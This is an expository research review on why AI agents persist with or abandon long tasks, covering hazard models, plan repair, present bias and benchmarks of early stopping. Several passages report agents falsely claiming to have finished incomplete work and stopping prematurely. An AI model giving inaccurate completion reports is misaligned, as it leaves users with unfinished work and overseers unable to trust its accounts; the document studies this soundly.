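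*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that success rates pooled across tasks can't reveal whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next step, falls during a task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on the others. Over all tasks, it succeeds about 51% of the time at 10 steps and 41% at 20. The first ten steps eliminate about half of the runs, but the next ten eliminate fewer than a fifth of those that remain. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant on every task, because the runs that survive the first ten steps are mostly on easy tasks.

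Zhao's remedy is to run each task twice. If the hazard is constant within each task, both runs of a 10-step task should succeed as often as one run of a 20-step task, which is 41% of the time in this example. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard is rising within the task. Five leading models showed this pattern in the first of METR's two data releases, but the result for the second release depended on how METR had estimated human working time. Zhao's method relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the result could also mean that human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

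This matters for an agent that estimates the cost of a long detour from its record on short ones. If the hazard rises, the agent will underestimate the cost per success and take some detours it should refuse.

The newest study, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), tested nine current models on harder and more realistic work. Each of its 69 programming projects had 5 to 15 steps that built on the agent's own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps and completing 18.5% of projects. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance, the model would complete an eight-step project, the median length, only about 1% of the time. Successes came in runs, with agents across all nine models passing 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure.

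Part of that gap must come from some projects being harder throughout. But Peng and colleagues describe a benchmark that controls for this by testing agents on the same bugs under two conditions. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier changes. So early mistakes do make later work harder. Per-step reliability still has a large effect on whether a long detour is worth taking, but r^n gives only a rough estimate of the detour's price for real agents.

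### Keeping the goal and changing the plan

An agent can give up a plan without giving up its goal. When Ana turns back from the flooded farm road and heads for the bridge, she changes her route but keeps her goal. If she can easily find another route, she has little reason to stick with the first one. She has more reason if she has promised to pick up a friend who is waiting beside the farm road, because changing routes would leave the friend stranded.

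Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, put this into a model. Something breaks part of an agent's plan, and the agent can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal. The three choices are worth:

repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n

replan: V − c_P − σ δ_P n

abandon: W

The plan has n actions left, and d is the share of them that are broken or depend on a broken one. Repairing the plan costs c_R, and making a new one costs c_P. A repaired plan may be worse than a new one by an amount Δ. Per action, repairing changes the plan by δ_R and making a new one changes it by δ_P. The *stability price*, σ, is the cost of each unit of change when other people or agents were relying on the old plan. W is the outside option, such as handing the task back to a person.

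The agent should abandon the goal when both repairing and replanning are worth less than W. As more of the plan breaks, repair loses value, while the value of replanning stays the same. So if replanning is worth more than W, the agent never abandons the goal, but repairs light damage and replans after heavy damage. If replanning is worth less than W, the agent repairs light damage and gives up after heavy damage, unless repair is worth more than W even when the whole plan is broken. The agent gives up at once if W is at least V.

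Tewari measures V from zero, so the value of the goal in the detour-cost model corresponds to V − W here. An extension of the model allows a new plan to fail with probability 1 − q, leaving the agent with W. Rearranging its payoffs, replanning beats abandonment when:

c_P/q < V − W − σ δ_P n

The left side is the price of success. The right side is the usual threshold minus the harm that changing the plan does to those who relied on it.

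In one of Tewari's illustrations the plan has 30 actions, V is 40, W is 30, and making a new plan costs 3. The best policy depends on the stability price:

| Stability price σ | Value of replanning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | Repair if less than about 32% of the plan is damaged, otherwise replan |
| 0.25 | 31 | Repair if less than about 65% is damaged, otherwise replan |
| 0.5 | 25 | Repair if less than about 64% is damaged, otherwise abandon the goal |

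Suppose the agent becomes so capable that replanning is free. If nobody relies on the old plan, replanning is worth the full 40, however bad the damage. The agent never gives up the goal, but it discards its plan at every disturbance. Tewari proves more generally that when replanning is free and beats the outside option, the agent has reason to keep a damaged plan only if others rely on it. The exception is when small repairs are also free and restore the plan's full value, since the agent then loses nothing by patching it.

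With a stability price of 0.5, free replanning is worth only 28, less than the outside option, so the agent still gives up when the damage is bad enough. Like the permit fee, the harm to others doesn't shrink as the agent gets better at planning.

How much of a plan a broken action affects also depends on the plan's structure. If each of the 30 actions depends on the one before, breaking one at random affects about half of the plan on average. If the plan consists of three separate chains of ten, it affects about 18%. With a stability price of 0, an agent facing the average damage would replan in the first case and repair in the second.

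Tewari's results are mathematical, and the paper reports no experiments with working agents. It cites earlier experiments that support an important assumption, that new plans differ more from the old plan than repaired plans do. In a 2006 experiment with automated planners, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. In a 2026 test of travel-planning agents, repair kept 86–92% of the itinerary and replanning kept 57–65%. Neither result shows whether real agents abandon goals at the right time.

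Real agents can also persist with a plan for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models filled fishing nets by accepting offers of sea animals. An earlier study had found that people keep working on their current net long after they would do better to switch. GPT-5 was even more reluctant to switch. When it did switch, it chose the next net as well as people did, but it filled fewer nets overall. If the goal is to fill as many nets as possible, each net is only a means to that goal, and GPT-5 did worse because it stayed with its current net too long.

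### Measuring persistence apart from ability

A capable agent can behave like an eager one, so researchers need to know what an agent can do before they can interpret how long it keeps trying. Everitt and colleagues try to account for capability by measuring goal-directedness as an agent's actual improvement over chance divided by the improvement it could achieve. To find out what each model could achieve, they tested the parts of a task separately.

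For example, the researchers asked a model to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked. They recorded its errors and simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made errors of the same size when choosing blocks. If the tower the model actually built was shorter than the simulated one, the model was not using an ability it had just shown. The researchers checked separately that the longer text of the larger task did not cause the shortfall.

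The eight models, all from early 2025 or before, ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the measure seems to capture something stable about them. It also differs from skill. GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower on the measure. The models ranked in a similar order on willingness to rebuild a collapsed tower, except among the Gemini models.

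A low score can still have more than one cause. Each new measurement gives the model less information than the last, so at some point it should stop. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a possible competing goal. Because every measurement makes the answer longer, such a model may stop early even though its goal of building a good tower is as strong as any other model's. A high count can also be misleading, since some of the weaker models repeated measurements because they were stuck in a loop, not because they were pursuing the goal.

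The researchers came closer to varying only the value of the goal when they changed the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Neither instruction makes measurements easier or the model better at measuring. But even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could do, so a lack of urging was not the main thing holding it back.

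More recent models also leave resources unused. In Zeng and colleagues' programming projects, agents had two to four hours for each step, but only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem, so stopping early often wasn't giving up. An agent that thinks it has reached its goal has no reason to look for a detour, however much it values the goal.

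Another 26% of failed steps are better evidence about persistence. In these steps, the agent listed failed checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with over an hour left. It may have judged that further attempts weren't worth the effort, or had no more ideas. The two Claude models admitted to gaps in their failed work more often than the others did, so counting how often each model stopped despite known failures would make them look less persistent, when they may only have been better at noticing problems or more honest about them.

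Brown, Du Toit and colleagues took a different approach in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, by looking for simple tests that predict performance on long tasks. They designed small tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, in which models fix reported problems in real software. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds. The tests correctly predicted SWE-bench scores, but with large margins of error.

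Such tests could save a lot of time and money, and we can use one score to forecast another without knowing why they correlate. But a correlation across models doesn't show whether persistence causes success. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training, which can improve both scores. Making a particular model more persistent might not improve its coding, or might make it waste hours on a bad approach.

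We also can't use the correlation to determine which models value the goal more. If we treat the agent at k = 1, 2, 5 and 10 as four different AI models, the correlation between the number of detours they will try and their chances of success is 0.94, even though all four value the goal at 10. Four agents with k = 1 and goals worth 10, 20, 50 and 100 would produce exactly the same numbers.

To separate the two, a researcher would have to keep the model the same and vary how much effort it takes to try again. The collapsing tower could have 5 blocks in one trial and 50 in another, and the point at which the model stopped rebuilding would show roughly how much effort it would accept. To compare two models, the researcher would also need to know how much effort each one needs to place a block.

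## Several obstacles in a row: why persistence can jump

In the examples so far, one working detour was enough to reach the goal, but many goals require several. If Ana has to get past a flooded road, then a closed bridge, then a fallen tree, getting past the flood helps only if she can also get past the bridge and the tree. The effort she should spend on the flood therefore depends on how much she expects to spend on the other two obstacles.

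Suppose an agent must get past m obstacles to reach its goal. Each obstacle has one detour, which always works. The agent learns a detour's cost when it reaches the obstacle, then either takes the detour or quits. At capability k = 1, each cost is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Greater capability divides every cost by k. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and partial progress is worth nothing.

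### Working backward from the goal

The easiest way to find the agent's best policy is to start at the end. Take three obstacles and k = 1.

At the last obstacle, the agent needs only one more detour to reach a goal worth 1. The detour's cost is never more than 1, so the agent always takes it. The average cost is 1/2, so reaching the last obstacle is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

At the second obstacle, the agent will therefore take any detour that costs at most 1/2. Half of all detours fall within this limit, and their average cost is 1/4, so reaching the second obstacle is worth 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/8.

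At the first obstacle, the agent takes a detour only if its cost is at most 1/8, which is true of one detour in eight. Its chance of finishing is 1/8 × 1/2 × 1, or 6.25%.

For other values of k, it is simplest to multiply everything by k. The costs then run from 0 to 1 again, and the goal is worth k. Let w(j) be the value, in these units, of having j obstacles still to pass:

w(0) = k

w(j) = w(j−1) − 1/2, if w(j−1) is at least 1

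w(j) = w(j−1)²/2, if w(j−1) is less than 1

The second line covers an agent that pays whatever the detour costs, which is 1/2 on average. In the third line, the agent pays with probability w(j−1), and when it does, it gains half of w(j−1) on average. An agent with j obstacles beyond the present one pays if the cost is at most w(j), so:

chance of finishing = min(1, w(0)) × min(1, w(1)) × … × min(1, w(m−1))

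| Obstacles | k | Most it will pay at the first obstacle (scaled units) | Chance of finishing | Average number of obstacles passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.125 | 6.25% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

With three obstacles, capability has to double to take the agent from 6.25% to certainty. With ten, it has to rise by only 22%. With a hundred, it has to rise by only 2%, from 49.5 to 50.5. The agent's objective is the same throughout. Because its choices depend only on the product kV, a 22% rise in the value of the goal would have the same effect on the ten-obstacle task.

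The jump is steep because the expected cost of all the later detours reduces the cost the agent will accept for the first one. In the ten-obstacle task, the nine later detours cost 4.5 on average. If the goal is worth 4.5, almost nothing is left over for the first detour. If it is worth 5.5, there is 1 left over, which covers even the most costly detour. The chance of finishing does take intermediate values, such as 75% at k = 5.25, but someone who tested the agent only at k = 4 and k = 6 would see it go from one success in about 2,000 attempts to no failures.

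### Where a weak agent quits

In the three-obstacle task at k = 1, the highest detour cost the agent will accept is 0.125 at the first obstacle, 0.5 at the second and 1 at the third. It therefore quits at the first obstacle 87.5% of the time, at the second 6.25% of the time, and never at the third. The limit rises because less of the task remains at each obstacle. Earlier detour costs play no part in the calculation, so the agent is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

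With ten obstacles and k = 4.5, the agent also quits at the first obstacle 87.5% of the time, but if it gets past the second it always finishes. If we started it at the third obstacle, we would conclude that it never gives up. This suggests testing a real agent that stops early in long tasks by starting it partway through, after someone else has done the first part well. If it had stopped because too much work remained, it should now carry on. If it had failed because it makes mistakes at a steady rate, it should still make them at that rate, wherever it starts.

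As with a list of separate detours, an unlucky agent can spend more than the goal is worth. At k = 5.5, ten detours cost 0.91 on average but could cost as much as 1.8.

### What softens the jump

The jump depends on several assumptions. The first is that every task has the same number of obstacles, which is rarely true of real tasks. If an agent faces an equal mix of tasks with 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 obstacles, it starts finishing each length at a different value of k, so its overall success rate rises gradually.

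The agent may also be wrong about the costs. Suppose it thinks detours cost a fifth less than they do and doesn't correct the error along the way. At k = 4.5 it finishes the ten-obstacle task 90% of the time instead of 6.25%. If it thinks they cost a fifth more, it finishes only 14% of the time at k = 5.5, where an agent with correct estimates would always finish. Across agents that err in different directions, the average completion rate rises gradually with k instead of jumping.

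Finally, the costs within a task may be high or low together. In the extreme case, all ten detours cost the same, and the agent knows this. It can then work out the total from the first cost, and it continues if that total is at most k. Its chance of finishing is k/10, which rises steadily with k, without a jump.

| | k = 4.5 | k = 5 | k = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten obstacles with independent costs | 6% | 50% | 100% |
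| Equal mix of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 obstacles | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Equal mix of agents that judge costs a fifth too low, correctly, and a fifth too high | 32% | 50% | 71% |
| Ten obstacles that all cost the same | 45% | 50% | 55% |

We should expect a sharp jump in persistence only when an agent faces similar tasks, knows roughly how much effort they take, and meets mostly unrelated obstacles. Average persistence across varied tasks could rise smoothly even if the agent's persistence jumps on each one.

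### Quitting tasks that are worth finishing

The agent in the chain quits when it finds that a detour has a high cost, but people also abandon projects when nothing unexpected has happened. One explanation is *present bias*, the tendency to give immediate costs more weight than later costs and benefits.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose links are steps, each with a cost. In its simplest example of abandonment, the first step costs 1, the second costs 4, and the reward for finishing is 7. The task is worth doing, since it costs 5 in total. But the agent counts only the immediate step in full, and halves later costs and the reward. At the start it compares a cost of 1 + 4/2 = 3 with a reward of 7/2 = 3.5, so it begins. After the first step, the second is immediate and counts in full, so the agent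 compares 4 with 3.5 and quits.

The agent has incurred the first cost for nothing, and it gave up closer to the goal, whereas the agent in the chain becomes more willing to accept costs as it gets closer. Greater capability helps here too. If it lowers all costs by a factor of 1.15, the second step costs just under 3.5, and the agent finishes.

In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has two projects to complete in a three-week course. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing is worth 16. Doing the projects in separate weeks takes the least effort, 9 units in total, but the student, with the same bias, puts both off until the last week. She then compares 9 units of immediate effort with half the value of passing, which is 8, and drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second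 week, she finishes. Such a deadline only removes options, so it could never help an agent without the bias.

In both examples the agent is *naive*, meaning it doesn't foresee its own bias. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, studied *sophisticated* agents, which do foresee it. A sophisticated agent works backward, like the agent in the chain, and works out what its later self would do at each stage, so it never starts a task it will abandon. With steps costing 1 and 4 and a reward of 7, it would foresee quitting at the second step and so wouldn't take the first. It avoids the wasted first step but still misses a task worth doing.

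Foresight has an odd side effect. Suppose an agent that counts immediate costs double must first take a step costing 3. It can then finish at once for 3, or put off the last step for free, after which finishing costs 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it completes this task for a reward of 9 or 11, but not for 10:

- With a reward of 9, the agent knows that it would never pay the postponed cost, which would feel like 10. It therefore won't postpone, and the whole task feels like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 at the start, which is just acceptable.
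- With a reward of 10, it knows that it would postpone and then pay. The task now feels like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, so it doesn't start.
- With a reward of 11, it is willing to start even though it knows that it will postpone.

Greater capability can have the same odd effect as a larger reward. An agent that barely accepts the task for a reward of 9 would refuse it after becoming 11% more capable, and accept it again at 22%. In the chain, however, greater capability never makes the agent less likely to finish.

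Present bias can also make someone look more persistent than they are. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) gives the example of Bob, who has until Friday to write some reviews that take six hours. Each day he can instead spend three hours on a distraction and plan to write the reviews tomorrow. He counts tomorrow's work at half, so waiting also feels like six hours (three today plus half of six), and he tosses a coin to decide. If he gets the distraction every day until Friday, he spends 18 hours in all, three times what the reviews required. The extra 12 hours come from delay and don't show that he cares more about the reviews.

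### Stopping, making mistakes and losing track

An AI agent that fails a long task may have chosen to stop, made a mistake it didn't notice, or lost track of what it had already done. Suppose its task is to find 100 files. It might stop after 60, submit 100 of which 40 are wrong, or keep finding the same 60 until its time runs out. Each case produces 60 correct files, but the agent gave up only in the first.

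Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could keep a running total, in a setup that left no room for giving up. They supplied the plan and all the facts, and prompted the model again at every turn, so any failure was an error. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. In a test where the models were free to stop, a difference this large could easily be mistaken for a difference in determination.

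*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these kinds of failure. The researchers gave agents 36 tasks, each of which was to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a certain kind, such as tests or documentation, in the code of open-source projects. A program checked every item the agent submitted. They define *quantitative goal persistence* as continuing until the checker has confirmed enough different items. They count a run as a *false completion* if the agent claims before then to have finished, and as *premature stopping* if it stops or turns to the user before then without claiming success.

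They ran each agent under three control programs. A standard program let the agent stop when it liked. A blocking program refused to let it stop before the checker had confirmed the full count. A tracking program also remembered what the agent had submitted and which search results it had seen, and steered it towards new ones. With LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, the success rates were:

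| Model | Standard | Blocking | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | 3% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 22% | 78% |

For GPT-4.1, blocking early stops added 8 percentage points, which could be chance, and tracking progress added 42. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 58% of its runs under the standard program, but forcing it to continue hardly helped, because about three-quarters of what it then submitted repeated earlier items. An agent that has lost track has poor odds on each further attempt and would need a lot of effort to succeed, so stopping may be sensible even though it looks like giving up.

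Part of the gain from tracking came from the program doing some of the agent's work, since it could submit suitable items that the agent had seen but not handed in. Without this feature, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 72% to 44%. A general-purpose memory allows a cleaner comparison. With one, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72% of the tasks under the standard program, and it stopped early in every run that failed. Losing track was therefore the larger problem, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes stopped early after that problem was solved.

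Cai and colleagues found similar results with small data-processing jobs. Agents without a general-purpose memory completed no sets under the standard or blocking program, but tracking raised their success to between 25% and 50%. Agents with such a memory completed between 4% and 50% of the sets under the standard program. GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest model, did best with tracking but worst with a memory, so more capable models weren't reliably more persistent here.

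The researchers also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4. Each solved seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three of nine with a target of 100. If the second 50 items were as hard as the first, we would expect five or six successes. Performance may therefore get worse as the task goes on, though nine tasks are too few to be sure. Telling the agents to keep a checklist did not change how many tasks they solved.

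### Early stopping in newer agents

Longer tasks provide stronger evidence of early stopping. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks, such as rebooking passengers and publishing linked documents. It measured a task's size by how much text a successful reference solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to about a million. Agents could make more tool calls than the reference solution needed.

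The average share of goals that agents completed fell from 90% on the smallest tasks to 47% on the largest. Among failed runs that ended with the agent's own final answer, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its tool calls in 2.4% of runs on the smallest tasks and 54% on the largest. Gemini 3.8 Flash typically had 18% of its calls left when it submitted a failed answer to a small task, and 96% left on a large one.

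The chain predicts that an agent that isn't capable enough will quit nearer the start as the task gets longer. Gemini's results on the logistics tasks fit this prediction and are hard to explain by a steady rate of error. It completed 57% of the goals in tasks of about 256,000 tokens, but only 2% in tasks twice as large. If it were making mistakes at a steady rate, it should have got about as far into the larger tasks before failing, but it failed much earlier. The larger tasks were possible, since Grok 4.6 completed nearly all of their goals. However, Gemini may have stopped because the amount of information confused it, not because it judged the work not worth doing.

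When agents failed a check on one part of a task, they kept trying without ever passing it in 6% of cases on the smallest tasks and 16% on the largest. They dropped that part without checking it again in 5% and 10% of cases, respectively. Both outcomes were more common on the largest tasks, so early stopping explains only part of the decline.

Sometimes an agent stops because it wrongly thinks it has finished. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools, and 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent marked the task complete. One of these agents had delivered only a partial file, with nearly 4.95 million tokens of its budget left. In other cases the agent seems to react to a limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too soon when it sensed that it was nearing the limit on how much text it could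 take in. Stopping would make sense if the agent were about to run out of room, but that can't explain one of Liu and colleagues' examples, in which GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages. It had used a tenth of its tool calls and had not yet needed to condense its earlier work, and when the system prompted it to confirm, it submitted a final answer again.

A stated limit can also keep an agent going for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents queried a source that kept failing. When the researchers doubled the budget named in the prompt from 8 actions to 16, the agents typically gave their answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, with no more success. A larger budget doesn't make a useless source more likely to help, so an agent that weighed costs against odds would have stopped at the same point both times.

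Preventing an agent from stopping without good reason is fairly easy. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents took over unfinished tasks. Under an ordinary control program, they stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs. When they had to supply evidence that the task was complete, they never stopped without adequate support. But an agent that can't stop doesn't necessarily finish, as Cai and colleagues' blocking program showed.

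The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in their main set-up and again in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its success rate was 18% in the main set-up and 84% in Codex, and the number of failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. A chain of obstacles would produce a jump that large if Codex made each step take somewhat less effort. But Codex also managed the model's memory differently, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model had been giving up or losing track.

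## Finding more detours

So far the agent has known all its detours from the start, and greater capability has changed only their costs and odds. But a more capable agent may also find detours that a less capable one would miss. This can make it persist longer even if none of the detours it already knew falls in cost.

Suppose detours are independent, and each has a 5% chance of being worth trying, meaning that its cost divided by its chance of success is below V. Suppose also that a detour worth trying works half the time.

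| Detours the agent sees | Chance that at least one is affordable | Average number affordable | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 5 | 92% |

An agent that sees 100 detours will often keep going after three or four failures, while one that sees only 5 usually gives up without trying any, even if both value the goal equally and detours take the same effort for each.

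An agent that finds more detours also tends to find one with a lower cost. If V is 10 and detour costs are spread evenly between 0 and 200, the lowest of 5 costs averages about 33, which is above V, and the lowest of 100 averages about 2, which is below it.

Finding more detours can look from outside just like a fall in costs. If detour costs are evenly spread, halving them all doubles the share of acceptable detours to 10%, so an agent that finds 5 detours has an acceptable one 41% of the time. An agent with the old costs that finds 10 has one 40% of the time. To tell these agents apart, we would need to know whether they had previously refused the routes they now take, which would point to lower costs, or had never thought of them.

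The extra detours must also differ from each other. If 100 detours fall into five groups of 20, with the same cost within each group, the chance of finding one with a low enough cost is back to 23%. For example, if Ana knows twenty trains to the next town but they all use the flooded line, she can't take any of them.

### Routes never noticed and routes refused

Suppose Ben, who went home when the trains stopped, had two other ways to reach the dinner. A taxi would certainly have got him there, but it cost 90 and the dinner was worth only 60 to him, so he refused it. His neighbour was driving to the dinner and would have taken him for free, but Ben didn't know that. An observer who saw him go home couldn't tell, for either option, whether he had rejected it or not known about it.

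One way to find out is to tell him about each route. He will accept the lift as soon as he hears of it, but telling him about the taxi will change nothing because he already knows about it. The other way is to lower the price of each route. He will take the taxi if the fare falls to 45, but a discount on the lift won't affect his choice while he doesn't know the lift exists.

But telling someone about a route usually also changes how likely they think it is to work. If a friend says "take the farm road, I've just driven it", Ana learns both that the road exists and that it is open, which makes her more confident of getting through. If she then sets out, we can't tell whether the farm road was new to her or she had already considered it and judged it too risky.

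There is also a case in between. Ben might know that his neighbour has a car and that she is friends with the host, without connecting these facts. He has all the information he needs, but has not recognised that it gives him a route.

### Paying to think of new routes

Ben could have looked for more routes by phoning friends or studying a map, but that takes effort too. An agent therefore has to decide whether finding another detour is worth the effort.

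Suppose a goal is worth 10 and each new idea works with probability 0.1, however many have failed before. If thinking of an idea and trying it cost 1.1 together, the expected cost of success is 11, which is more than the goal is worth, so the agent makes no attempts. If that cost per idea falls by 18%, to 0.9, the expected cost of success is 9, and the agent keeps producing and trying ideas until one works, which takes ten attempts on average.

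How the cost divides between thinking and trying also matters. Suppose the combined cost of 1.1 consists of 0.6 for thinking of an idea and 0.5 for trying it. The agent won't look for ideas of its own. But if a friend gives it a list of ten, each has a price of only 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the agent will try them in turn until one succeeds or the list runs out. The chance that one succeeds is 65%. An observer might mistakenly think the friend had made the agent care more about the goal.

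In practice, later ideas are usually worse, because people tend to think of the best ones first. If the first idea has a 20% chance of working and each later one is 10% less likely to work than the one before, an agent with a combined cost of 0.9 gives up after eight failures. With half that cost, it would try up to fifteen ideas.

### Bad idea or hard problem?

In these examples, a failed idea gives the agent no information about the next one, but failures often do. If a mathematician works on a proof for a month without success, the approach may be wrong, or the theorem may be so hard that even a correct approach could easily take longer. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) works out what a solver should do when it can't tell which.

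In the model, the solver starts with no approaches and can brainstorm each new one at a cost c. An approach is valid with probability ν₀; otherwise it is flawed and never works. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a random time, at an average rate λ. This rate is higher if the problem is easy (λ_E) than if it is hard (λ_H), and the problem is hard with probability δ₀. Success is worth 1, but the solver discounts later success at a rate r. At any moment, it has one unit of effort to divide among its approaches, and working uses up only time.

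If the solver knows how hard the problem is, it should start when:

c < ν₀ × λ/(r + λ)

The right side is the chance that an approach is valid, multiplied by a factor for the expected wait. The problem is worth starting only if the ratio of c to the right side is below 1, the value of the goal. If the difficulty is unknown, the solver averages the right side over the two possible difficulties. One of Wu's examples has ν₀ = 0.75, δ₀ = 0.5, λ_E = 2, λ_H = 1, r = 1 and c = 0.1. The average is about 0.44 and the ratio about 0.23, so the problem is well worth starting.

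When the difficulty is known, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed time, then switch to a new one and never go back. This time is shorter when new approaches are easier to think of or when valid ones succeed faster, so a more capable solver drops each approach sooner. It may look impatient while working on a single approach, but it keeps trying new ones until it succeeds.

Uncertainty about the difficulty changes this. After effort K on an approach without success, the probability that the approach is valid is:

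ν(K) = ν₀e^(−λK) / (ν₀e^(−λK) + 1 − ν₀)

With the numbers above, one unit of fruitless work lowers this probability from 75% to 29% if the problem is easy, but only to 52% if it is hard. Failure is also more likely on a hard problem, so the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability that the first approach is valid is now 43%.

Suppose the solver then spends one unit on a second approach, again without success. The problem is now 69% likely to be hard. The first approach is 45% likely to be valid, slightly more than before, because a hard problem would explain why a valid approach had not worked yet.

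Returning to the first approach has become more attractive, but only by comparison with finding a new one. The expected rate of success from working on the first approach slips from 0.546 to 0.541, because even a valid approach is slow on a hard problem. The rate for a new approach falls further, from 1.05 to 0.98, and the solver has to spend effort finding one.

In Wu's example, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12. It then divides its effort between them until 2.25, when finding a third becomes worthwhile. It works on the third alone until all three have received equal effort, then on all three together. The pattern repeats, and each time the solver takes every approach further than before until finding another is worthwhile. This is the best policy in the model, though real solvers may behave differently. It means that returning to an abandoned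 idea can be sensible even when nothing about that idea has changed.

In the model, the solver never permanently stops brainstorming as long as hard problems are still solvable, even if it would have refused a problem it knew was hard. If it works long enough without success, it becomes nearly certain that all its current approaches are flawed. A flawed approach fails on easy and hard problems alike, so those failures are no longer evidence of difficulty. The solver's estimate of the probability that the problem is hard then returns to its original level, at which it was willing to start.

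If a hard problem is impossible, however, the solver tries only a limited number of approaches. With even odds at the start and a 75% chance that each approach is valid if the problem is solvable, the problem is 80% likely to be impossible after one approach fails completely, 94% after two fail, and 98% after three.

Wu also considers an entrepreneur who does the work but shares the reward with an investor. The smaller the entrepreneur's share, the fewer approaches they will have tried by any given time. An agent that values a goal less will look for fewer routes, just as it would if ideas took more effort. This complicates the distinction between routes refused and routes never noticed, since Ben may have failed to notice the lift because he didn't care enough to look for one.

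### Giving agents the route

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) came close to directly testing whether AI agents give up because the routes they know take too much effort or because they haven't found the right one. It uses 47 simulated cases based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care. In one, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair, and the agent has to find out who can prescribe, pay for and deliver a new one. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and learns about others by asking. It can take up to 150 actions.

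A run is a *strict pass* if the agent achieves every required outcome, has the necessary permissions and evidence, and does nothing the case prohibits. Across 14 models, agents achieved all the required outcomes in 47% of runs, and 34% of runs were strict passes. Of the incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent closed the case before finishing the required work, and only 21% reached the action limit.

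The researchers then changed one thing at a time for two of the models. These are the strict-pass rates:

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 29.8% | 44.0% |
| With a verified route | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| Without friction | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| With less reasoning | 10.6% | 17.0% |

The verified route was a list of steps that a program had already shown to be safe and sufficient. Friction meant obstacles such as unanswered calls, long delays, deadlines and contacts who turned out to be irrelevant.

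If the cost mechanism is right, removing friction should help, because the agent needs fewer attempts and wastes less effort. It didn't help either model, though Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that some of the friction may have given agents useful information. The test is also weaker than it looks, because an agent can wait several simulated days with a single action, so removing a long delay saves it almost no effort.

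Knowing the route, by contrast, made a very large difference. Both models did the work once they knew what it was. This supports the option mechanism, in which an agent gives up because it hasn't found a good enough route. The incomplete runs also support it. Among those that ended before the action limit, 82% still lacked some required fact, document or status report. In the other 18%, the agent only had to carry out the remaining actions.

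But besides adding an option, the verified route raised the odds of success and saved the agent the effort of exploring. It also showed the agent how much work remained. This may have mattered a lot, because 32% of the final reports that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had not achieved all the outcomes, and an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished may need a checklist more than a new route.

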